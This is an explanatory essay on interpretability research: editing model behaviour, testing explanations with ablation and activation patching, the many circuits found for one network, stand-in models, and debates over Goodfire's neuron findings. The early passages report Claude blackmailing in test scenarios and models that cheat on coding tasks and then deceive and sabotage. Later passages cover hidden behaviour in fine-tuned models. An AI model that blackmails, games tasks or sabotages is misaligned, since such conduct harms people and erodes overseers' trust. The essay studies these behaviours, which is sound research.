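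The effect of an edit can therefore be too narrow. The developer who disconnected the career-gap part wanted to leave everything else alone, but a company that trains a model not to blackmail people wants it to become more trustworthy in general. How narrow the effect should be depends on how much of the model's behaviour the fault affects, and the developer has to know this before she can say what the edit should change.

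Another set of examples carried over better. In these, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked the AI for advice, so the AI itself had no temptation to resist. This training achieved the same improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth of the material, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, not much lower than before the training.

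In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They had expected the documents to help, partly because they thought Claude was falling back on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

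Kutasov and colleagues had a reason to expect the improvement they got. That is better than blind trial and error, but they predicted the direction of the effect, not its size, and other results surprised them. For instance, adding descriptions of software tools to training conversations reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use there. They say that gaps in their understanding limit their ability to predict how the methods will work in new settings.

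Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, as of December 2026, Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character still often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gives anticipating the effects of training as one reason the company needs interpretability now. This is compatible with the earlier results, because *Teaching Claude Why* highlights the methods that carried over unusually well to new contexts. Developers cannot assume that training will stay narrow either, because models that learn to cheat on programming tasks sometimes begin to deceive people and attempt sabotage in other settings.

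### What a failed intervention shows

When an edit doesn't work, the developer may have misunderstood the mechanism, or she may have understood it but lacked a good enough tool to change it, just as astronomers understand eclipses but cannot prevent them. Another part of the neural network may also do the same job as the part she removed, so removing only one changes little. Her account of the part she removed could then be correct but incomplete.

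How much a failure counts against an account depends on how good the tool is. Suppose the developer is 70% confident that she has found the part that penalises career gaps. If she is wrong, the edit still has a 10% chance of working by luck. If she is right, it works with probability s. By Bayes' rule, her confidence after a failure should be

0.7(1 − s) / [0.7(1 − s) + 0.3 × 0.9]

If a crude tool works 60% of the time when the account is right, a failure lowers her confidence from 70% to about 51%. If a more precise tool works 95% of the time, a failure lowers it to about 11%. A failure is therefore strong evidence against the account only when the tool is reliable. Researchers who use interventions to check explanations face the same problem. They can estimate s, the tool's success rate when the account is right, by trying the tool on a model with a deliberately planted mechanism.

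They can also keep the idea and improve the tool. In Anthropic's first attempt, examples of good behaviour reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. Better examples of the same kind brought it down to 3%, so the first drop was small mainly because of the examples used, and not because examples have little effect on how a model handles such dilemmas.

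## Explaining how a model works and rebuilding it

A developer may correct a model's fault by trial and error without being able to explain how the model works. A complete explanation comes close to a design. A watchmaker who can describe every wheel and spring in a watch, and how each one moves the next, has nearly written the instructions for making another. Most explanations are much less complete. A hiring manager might truthfully tell an applicant that her career gap counted against her without knowing how to build a system that ranks applicants.

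### What an explanation has to describe

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for an explanation in that field. It must be "model-level", meaning it concerns the neural network itself and not the product around it, such as a chatbot that can search the web. It must be "ontic", meaning it refers to things that exist in the network and not to convenient fictions. It must be "causal-mechanistic", meaning it traces the steps from input to output without gaps. And it must be falsifiable, meaning some test could show that it is wrong.

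OpenAI's account of its quotation-mark circuit seems to meet all four conditions, since it traces the steps from the opening mark to the closing one. "The model closes quotations in order to write working code" does not meet them, because it gives a purpose but no steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place other kinds of explanation in a different kind of research, without claiming they are useless. The model-level condition also has a drawback, because the public uses whole products. When a product combines several models, explaining one network may not explain much of what the product does, much as studying one bird doesn't explain the movements of a flock.

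An explanation can meet these conditions and still be wrong, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask whether it is faithful. Researchers often call an explanation faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and propose a stronger standard, explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps to match too. For each layer i of the network, the explanation implies internal values sᵢ, which can be compared with the network's actual activity xᵢ. An explanation is more faithful the more closely sᵢ matches xᵢ at every layer, over the inputs it is meant to cover.

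Two pupils can work out 18 × 5 by different steps. One multiplies 18 by 10 to get 180, then halves it to get 90. The other works out 20 × 5 = 100 and subtracts 2 × 5 = 10. Both methods work for any number, so a teacher can't tell from the answers alone who used which, and needs to see some of the working, such as a "180" on a scrap of paper.

### Cutting and swapping parts

Researchers can read and alter a neural network's internal workings. The simplest test of an explanation is to remove a part that it describes as essential and see whether the behaviour stops. Researchers can also remove everything else and see whether the behaviour survives, as OpenAI did with its circuit.

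Swapping a part's activity is often more informative than removing the part. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, activation patching, which takes three runs. The researcher runs the network on one input and records its internal activity, then runs it on a second input that differs in the relevant respect. The third run repeats one of these but replaces a single part's activity with that part's activity from the other.

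Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher explains this by proposing that one part holds the sum of the first two. When the input is 1, 2, 3, that part should hold 3, and the network outputs 6. When the input is 4, 5, 6, the part should hold 9. If the researcher repeats the first run but inserts the part's activity from the second, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, it probably doesn't use that part as proposed. This test is demanding because the researcher has to use the explanation to predict a particular wrong answer. Researchers can repeat it with many pairs of inputs and count how often the prediction is correct.

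Ayonrinde and Jaburi use similar tests to decide whether activity in a network represents something, such as a gap in an applicant's career. Someone must be able to tell from the activity whether the applicant has a gap. Removing that information must make the system do its task worse. Inserting the activity from an applicant with a gap into the run for an applicant without one should make the system more likely to treat the second applicant as having a gap.

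*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how removing neurons can give a misleading picture of what they do. Yavuz had a small language model choose between two possible capitals for each of ten countries. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the answers hardly changed, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons resemble a calculator's battery, which the calculator needs in order to add but which doesn't determine the answer. The first result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that they held the model's knowledge of capitals.

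### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation of a model may pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of some neural networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

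| A | B | A or B | Not both | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four middle columns show the intermediate results of the two methods. A network that used the first method should contain something like "A or B" and "not both", and one that used the second should contain something like the other two.

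The network had only two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. They then interpreted each circuit's neurons as logical steps. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 places that passed all the swapping tests, including at least one for each algorithm.

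Some of this variety is less worrying than it sounds. The 85 circuits include every subnetwork that gives the right answers, so some of them may differ only in parts that do nothing important. Also, the fact that a circuit can do the job alone is weak evidence that it does the job in the full network. But this objection is not enough to dismiss the 159 results from the swapping tests, which are meant to identify what the network uses.

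The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, which is slightly encouraging because large models have to perform many tasks. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

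To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow translations of any complexity. A match found this way is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Researchers usually avoid this problem by allowing only simple, linear translations, but then a good match is informative only if the network stores information in that form.

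### Whether it matters that there are many

The most reassuring reply is an experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, which suggests that circuits can look different and still work in the same way. They had five small language models copy sequences of words or word fragments, some common and some rare, and extracted 75 circuits with the same automated method. The circuits for common and rare items contained different connections. But connections found only for rare items also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained some small networks to use different parts for two rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the tests would probably have detected a large difference in the copying task too.

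Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a much less reassuring result by changing the search settings, not just the inputs. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published work, on one small language model completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Just under half produced a circuit, and Mahale turned each circuit into a short standard statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common mainly in the late layers. The circuits also behaved differently, with agreement barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.015).

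The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that random variation within one method may be harmless, but the choice of method is not. Mahale's headline figure partly reflects differences in circuit size. But even among circuits of the same size, statements that mentioned only layers disagreed 27% of the time.

Yavuz also found alternatives inside language models, using riddles with an intermediate step. For example, a model would change its answer to a question about *The Lion King* from "Scar", the villain, to "Simba" if Yavuz inserted the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the main character. Across three models, inserting all 12 neurons' activity shifted the preferred answer for 28 riddles. For 17 of these, either of two smaller groups with no neurons in common was enough to shift it. Such alternative groups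 were more common when the model's initial confidence in its answer was lower, though Yavuz noticed this pattern only after looking at some of the data.

Méloux and colleagues consider the practical view that an explanation need only support correct predictions and successful changes. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If two explanations of the hiring system made the same predictions for every application and every possible edit, the developer could use either. But nobody can try every edit to a large network, and two explanations that match on all the edits she has tried may differ on the one she is planning.

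Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a trained network contains only one explanation of its own behaviour, namely its internal computations. If so, the thousands of explanations that passed show that the tests are too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest making the tests stricter by requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. This should eliminate many candidates, but only the full list of weights would pass a test that allowed no omissions, and nobody can follow that list.

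### A chip that engineers already understand

Another way to check a method is to apply it to something people already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and studied it with standard neuroscience methods.

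They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. The transistors form simple devices, such as circuits that add two numbers, and a game fails if it needs the device that is broken. No transistor is specialised for *Donkey Kong*, but a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that some cells were.

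The other methods also found patterns that were real but not very helpful. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. One analysis identified the chip's clock signal and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but someone who knew about both would still be far from knowing how the chip runs a program.

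Engineers understand the chip at several levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next. An arithmetic unit adds numbers using adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Engineers know how each module's output depends on its input, and many students could name other ways to build the module. Someone with only the results of the removal experiment would know none of this.

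The study does not show that the tests used on neural networks fail in the same way. Jonas and Kording did not try swapping, and they only studied the chip while it was starting up a game. They say that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can do something like this by choosing a narrow task, such as closing quotation marks. But people designed the chip in modules, and nobody did that for a trained network, so the network may not have such a tidy structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that when networks learn methods that work on new cases, people can understand those methods. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

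### Whether an explanation must be true

Many explanations of opaque models are simplifications that nobody believes are exactly true. A common kind is a stand-in model, such as a short list of rules, that people fit to the opaque model's outputs and study in its place. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who says such explanations "must be wrong". She argues that if the stand-in matched the original perfectly, people would not need the original.

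In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) agrees that stand-ins are false but thinks they can still provide understanding, because what matters is whether a person can use them successfully, for example to work out what would have happened to a different applicant. Páez compares them to the idealisations of science, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". For instance, the simplest gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. Real molecules do both, but the law still helps explain why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) answers Rudin on similar grounds, arguing that science has never required strict truth, so the task is to tell useful idealisations from deceptive explanations.

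A less accurate model sometimes even seems to provide more understanding. For nearly thirty years, neuroscientists used a simple formula to infer how a person or animal intended to move an arm from the activity of brain cells. The formula assumes that each cell is most active for one direction of movement, and it adds up these directions, giving more weight to the more active cells. According to Chirimuuta, researchers now believe two of its assumptions are false. Neural networks are more accurate, but scientists cannot look at the cells' activity and say roughly what movement the network will predict. Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction vs. Understanding* that writing out the network's equations would not change this, because they would have too many terms for anyone to take in.

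Chirimuuta concludes that understanding doesn't require truth. But the simple formula is partly true, since adding up the preferred directions gives a useful estimate of the movement. Perhaps the understanding comes from that part, and the false assumptions only make the formula easier to use.

Suppose the company summarises the hiring system with one rule, "invite anyone with at least five years' experience", and the rule matches the system's decision on 960 of 1,000 applications. If the other 40 applicants all have about five years' experience, the rule is a fair simplification, because it is wrong only about borderline cases. If the 40 are instead all the experienced applicants with career gaps, and the system rejected every one of them, the rule is still 96% accurate. But Sam, who is checking for unfair treatment, would wrongly conclude from it that career gaps don't matter.

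A stand-in can also match every decision but be wrong about the cause. Perhaps the system checks for the word "senior" in the job title, and last year everyone with five years' experience happened to have it. April could spend years gaining experience at a company that doesn't use such titles, apply again, and get another rejection. The law of gases leaves things out, but it gets the cause right, because heating the air in a tyre does raise the pressure.

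Fleisher's defence of stand-ins also relies on their getting causes right. In *Idealization and Explainable AI* he argues that methods such as LIME help people without technical training because they leave out features with little causal importance and highlight the ones that matter. That describes a successful stand-in well, but somebody has to check that a particular stand-in fits the description. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. A person can understand a model through an explanation that is false in many details, as long as it is right about the causes they are asking about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept this too. Their "ontic" condition excludes convenient fictions from mechanistic interpretability, but they allow that such fictions can supply useful rules of thumb.

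Stand-ins also have mixed results by Páez's own standard, successful use. He describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice but did not help them predict its advice in new situations.

### What counts as designing a model

Designing a model means specifying its parts and how they work together to produce the required result, so training a network doesn't count. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects in photographs. After training, its knowledge of those objects is spread over millions of weights. A student could understand all of the code in an afternoon and still have no idea how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Some neuroscientists suspect that the rules by which brains develop and learn will likewise be easier to understand than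 the brains they produce.

Copying the file that contains a network's weights doesn't count as understanding the network either, even though the copy works perfectly. The file in a sense specifies every part, but the person who copied it cannot say what any part contributes, like someone who photocopies a recipe in a language they can't read. A good test is to change the requirements slightly. Someone who had designed the quotation-mark circuit could adapt it to close brackets as well, but someone who had only copied it would have to train a network to do so.

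In 2021 Cammarata and colleagues studied neurons that respond to curves in a trained image-recognition network. They worked out from the weights how earlier neurons, which detect short lines at different angles, combine to produce this response. They then followed their explanation to set the weights of a blank network by hand, and the new neurons detected curves in much the same way as the originals. If the explanation had left out anything essential, the hand-made version should have failed.

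Rebuilding a circuit by hand is a harder test than describing it in words, and harder to pass by repeating an explanation without understanding it. It still can't show that the original works the same way, since two different methods can give the same results. Detecting curves is also a simple, early step in recognising a picture, and nobody has rebuilt a whole chatbot this way.

Researchers can also make a network easier to explain by controlling its form before they train it, as OpenAI did when it forced nearly all of a small model's weights to zero. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) derives three requirements from what the user needs. The model's concepts must mean what they mean to the user, so if it labels something "round", the user should agree. Its output must depend only on those concepts. It must also combine them in ways the user can follow,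 which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions. Developers can reward a network for meeting these requirements during training, or build them into its structure, which guarantees that it meets them. Either way, they design only part of the model, and training determines the rest.

### Models that people can follow from the start

If explanations of opaque models are unreliable, the obvious alternative is to use models that don't need them. Sullivan reports that Rudin wants people to stop using opaque models when the stakes are high. A hospital, for example, could use a short list of rules that its doctors can read. This proposal doesn't depend on the claim that every explanation must be wrong. That claim seems too strong, because an explanation of one behaviour can be accurate without replacing the whole model. But the hospital would still have to check whether its explanation was accurate,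 which it can skip if it uses readable rules.

Rudin denies that readable models are always less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Chirimuuta accepts that Rudin and others have found cases where simpler models match neural networks. Páez cites a list of if-then rules for predicting strokes that is no more complicated than the scoring systems doctors already use. It did about as well as one standard statistical method and not much worse than two others. When a readable model does as well as an opaque one, a hospital or an employer seems to have little reason to choose the opaque one.

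But Chirimuuta expects a trade-off wherever the thing being modelled depends on many factors that interact in complicated ways, because no simple formula will fit it well. Conversation is presumably like this, since nobody has found a short list of rules for producing it as well as a modern chatbot does. So the company deciding whether to release its language model can't replace the model with such a list.

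Barbiero and colleagues reject the trade-off as an artefact of how people design models. They report that language models that meet their requirements perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, though this doesn't show that such models can match the best chatbots on the market. The first requirement may also be hard to meet in some fields, because it assumes that people already have words for whatever the model needs to use. A model that predicts strokes might do best with a pattern in brain scans that no doctor has named.

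Even where readable models are less accurate, they may lead to better decisions. Suppose an opaque model is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, and a readable one about 940. If specialists read the rules beforehand and correct one that would have given 25 patients the wrong result, the readable model will be right about 965. Similarly, the pneumonia model's rule about asthma alarmed researchers before any hospital relied on it. This advantage depends on somebody checking the rules in advance. People were worse at noticing a large mistake when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed them the workings of a simple model while they were using it. Rudin's proposal is therefore more promising where specialists check the rules first than where a busy doctor has to check them with each patient.

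## Understanding the parts and understanding the whole

A chatbot can't be written as a set of readable rules, so understanding how one works means studying a network with billions of weights, which researchers usually do one piece at a time. In the autumn of 2026, they argued publicly about how much they understood. One estimate was that people could now understand about 90% of the pieces of a large language model. Another was that they understood less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Both estimates could be right because they measure different things.

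### What Goodfire counted

The higher figure comes from Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire and used to study neurons at OpenAI. Many researchers, including him, had believed in "superposition", the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same neuron. If that were so, the contents of a neuron would be arbitrary, and people would have to untangle the network before they could study it. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to untangle it.

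Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in an image-recognition network, Inception v1, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he believes it responded to a V shape common to both. He also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

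The essay gives preliminary results for the language model Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of its neuron "poles" had one main function, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related functions. The researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

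A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity. The simplest neurons output only zero or positive numbers, but those in recent language models can also output negative numbers, which have the opposite effect on the rest of the network. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive for Colorado and strongly negative for recipes. Goodfire would count this as two poles with one job each, rather than one neuron with two unrelated jobs. Counting poles is reasonable, because the two signs have different effects, but it gives a higher percentage with one main job than counting neurons does. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles will have one main job in only 81% of neurons.

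The figures also depend on how weak a response has to be before the researchers ignore it. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It responds to one topic if only strong responses count, and perhaps three if weak ones do too. In the samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small and he considered only strong responses. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports a similar pattern in several other language models. Even the neurons most closely tied to one concept also responded to others, but mostly at different strengths, so a researcher who looks at only one range of strengths may see only one concept.

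Cammarata describes the percentage as a rough pointer and says he included it because early reviewers felt lost without a number. The rise from 1.7% to 90% can't be attributed to better understanding alone, because the researchers changed the models, the tools and the standard at the same time.

A neuron's job can also mean either what activates it or what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a version of Llama that is active when the text concerns either a password-cracking tool or the fourth Gospel. In both of these seemingly unrelated contexts, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". The tool is called John the Ripper, and tradition names John as the Gospel's author. An automated description of what activates this neuron did not mention the name.

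### Testing the descriptions

Plausible descriptions of neurons are easy to produce. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods can yield them even for untrained networks with random weights. The descriptions therefore need testing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested some in November for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers then checked what another model could do with a description alone.

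They used four tests. In detection, the task is to predict whether the neuron will fire in a given passage, and the model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In mode classification, the task is to identify which of the neuron's jobs, or "modes", a particular firing belongs to. The paper's abstract gives no score for this test. In simulation, the task is to predict how strongly the neuron will fire at each token (a word or piece of a word). Replacing the neuron's real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. In input synthesis, the task is to write new text that will activate the neuron, and the model's passages did so more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

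The detection score is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. A model given only the description "this neuron responds to Colorado" can reject a random passage about football, but it might not be able to predict whether the neuron also responds to Utah. Accuracy can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the model is 95% accurate on both kinds of passage. It will find 95 of the 100, but it will also wrongly pick out 4,995 of the other 99,900, so about 98% of its picks will be mistakes.

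Input synthesis is much harder to pass by luck, though an agent that can try many passages will sometimes succeed without a good description. It also tests only what activates the neuron most, so someone can pass without knowing which other inputs activate it less strongly.

Simulation seems the most informative of the tests, because it checks what the neuron contributes to the network. But the 73% applies to strong firings. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus with another experiment, in which they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. If weak firings hardly matter, a description can leave them out.

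*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), checks how general Goodfire's result is. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts, and to one shared group. Goodfire had kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared group alone. When the shared group is counted too, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. That is still a minority, so the correction weakens Goodfire's result but doesn't overturn it.

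### What Anthropic's study added

In November, Shone and Dunlap published work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked mainly at what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to follow a concept through the network. These results support Goodfire's view with a different kind of evidence, though adding two concepts at once is a narrower fault than serving two functions at different times.

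*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons chosen by the researchers or an AI agent generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

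Another result concerns "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying the neurons helped show how. A company that only questioned the model might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. So understanding some parts of a model can help a release committee even if nobody understands the whole model.

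### The replies

Other researchers were less impressed with the October essay. The news summary, which draws on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives three replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave the figure of less than 0.01% and wrote that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

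Potts's complaint has become less convincing since then, because the companion paper and Anthropic's study provide tests that the essay lacked. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* helps explain Nanda's view. In it, his team said in 2025 that it had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving particular safety problems. Someone with that aim would welcome clean neurons if they help with the problem. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that he did not know how much combinations of neurons matter.

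Some evidence suggests that combinations of neurons matter a good deal. Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, study groups of neurons because single ones often encode several concepts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares single neurons in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with patterns of activity across many. Single-neuron explanations reflected the network's workings less completely, and people found them harder to understand. AlexNet is old, though, and Cammarata's own results suggest that older architectures have messier neurons.

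The neurons are also only part of a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons but expects something like superposition in the "residual stream", the shared channel through which the layers pass information. If that is right, the neurons could be easy to interpret while the information passed between layers remained hard to interpret.

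The most important objection for a release decision concerns the texts on which Goodfire tested its descriptions. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability is supposed to reveal how a model will behave in unexpected situations, so descriptions should also work on gibberish, on puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts written to get around its safety training. The writer also suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

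### Parts described and workings accounted for

Goodfire's 90% is a share of parts, while Hilton's figure is about how much of a model's inner workings people understand. A new employee at a bank who learned the job titles of nine in ten colleagues would, in a sense, understand most of the staff but very little of how the bank makes decisions. The employee might still not know why the bank refused a particular loan, because that depends on who passed what to whom and what they did with it.

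A single decision can involve a very large number of parts. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one description per second, a person would need more than three days to read about the neurons the largest model needs for one token, and would still not know how they interact. So larger models may be harder to follow as a whole, even if their individual neurons are easier to describe.

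Researchers also study how the parts interact. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. They used this finding to build a method for tracing which neurons cause an output. Such a trace can turn a list of descriptions into an explanation, but any mistakes in the descriptions then add up.

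Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer a harmless question about poisonous plants. A developer explains the refusal as a chain of 100 steps, in which each neuron activates the next, and each of her descriptions has a 97% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain is right is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. She should expect about three of the steps to be wrong, and she won't know which. To have an even chance of getting the whole chain right, she would need each description to be correct 99.3% of the time.

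However, the errors may not be independent. One of Goodfire's tools used only the text before the point where a neuron fired, so it missed that the *Titanic* neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Such a tool would probably misdescribe many neurons that anticipate the next word and few others, so its errors would cluster in some chains. In the extreme case, 97 chains in 100 would be entirely right and the other three would be wrong at every step, so a whole chain would be right as often as a single step, 97% of the time. At the opposite extreme, every chain would contain exactly three errors and none would be entirely right. The 97% figure is therefore compatible with any chance from 0 to 97% of getting a whole chain right.

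An error in one step also does less harm if the network has several routes to the same result. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model recalls the fact through several paths. A developer who misdescribes one path might still be right about why the model gave its answer. But clustered errors can make things worse for the people who most need the explanation. If descriptions tend to fail on the unusual prompts that testingthewaters lists, they will be least reliable in the situations that worry a release committee.

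Even 100 correct descriptions might not be enough to understand the refusal, just as a list of transistors doesn't explain how a chip runs *Donkey Kong*. The developer also needs a shorter account of what the steps achieve together, for example that the model treats any question about poison as a request for help with a murder.

### Performance kept

Some measures are aimed directly at the whole. The most common is the share of performance that a model keeps when researchers replace some of its parts with what their explanation predicts. They first run the model normally and record its loss. They then remove the parts, usually by setting their activity to zero, and record the higher loss. Finally they insert the predicted activity and see how much of the damage this repairs:

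share kept = (loss with parts removed − loss with predictions inserted) / (loss with parts removed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, it rises to 10.0 when the researchers remove the parts by setting them to zero, and the predictions bring it down to 2.4. The predictions undo 7.6 of the 8.0 increase, so the share kept is 95%. But zero is an unnatural value for many parts and may severely disrupt the model. If the researchers instead fix each part at its average activity, the loss might rise only to 2.8. The same predictions would then undo 0.4 of the 0.8 increase, and the share kept would fall to 50% even though the explanation is the same.

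In 2024, researchers working on sparse autoencoders had a related problem. When they replaced a model's activity with a reconstruction, the loss rose by what looked like a small amount. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that this appearance was misleading, because the last small improvements in loss take enormous amounts of training. By his estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing several layers could make it worse still. In the discussion, another researcher, leogao, agreed that comparisons with a model whose activity is set to zero give misleadingly large numbers.

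A calculation of this kind could produce a figure as low as Hilton's. Suppose researchers replaced every neuron in a leading model with a simulation, and the result performed as well as a model trained with one ten-thousandth of the computing power. By that standard they would have accounted for 0.01% of the model, even if they could describe 90% of its neurons well. Hilton may have had a different calculation in mind, but the example shows that the two figures need not contradict each other.

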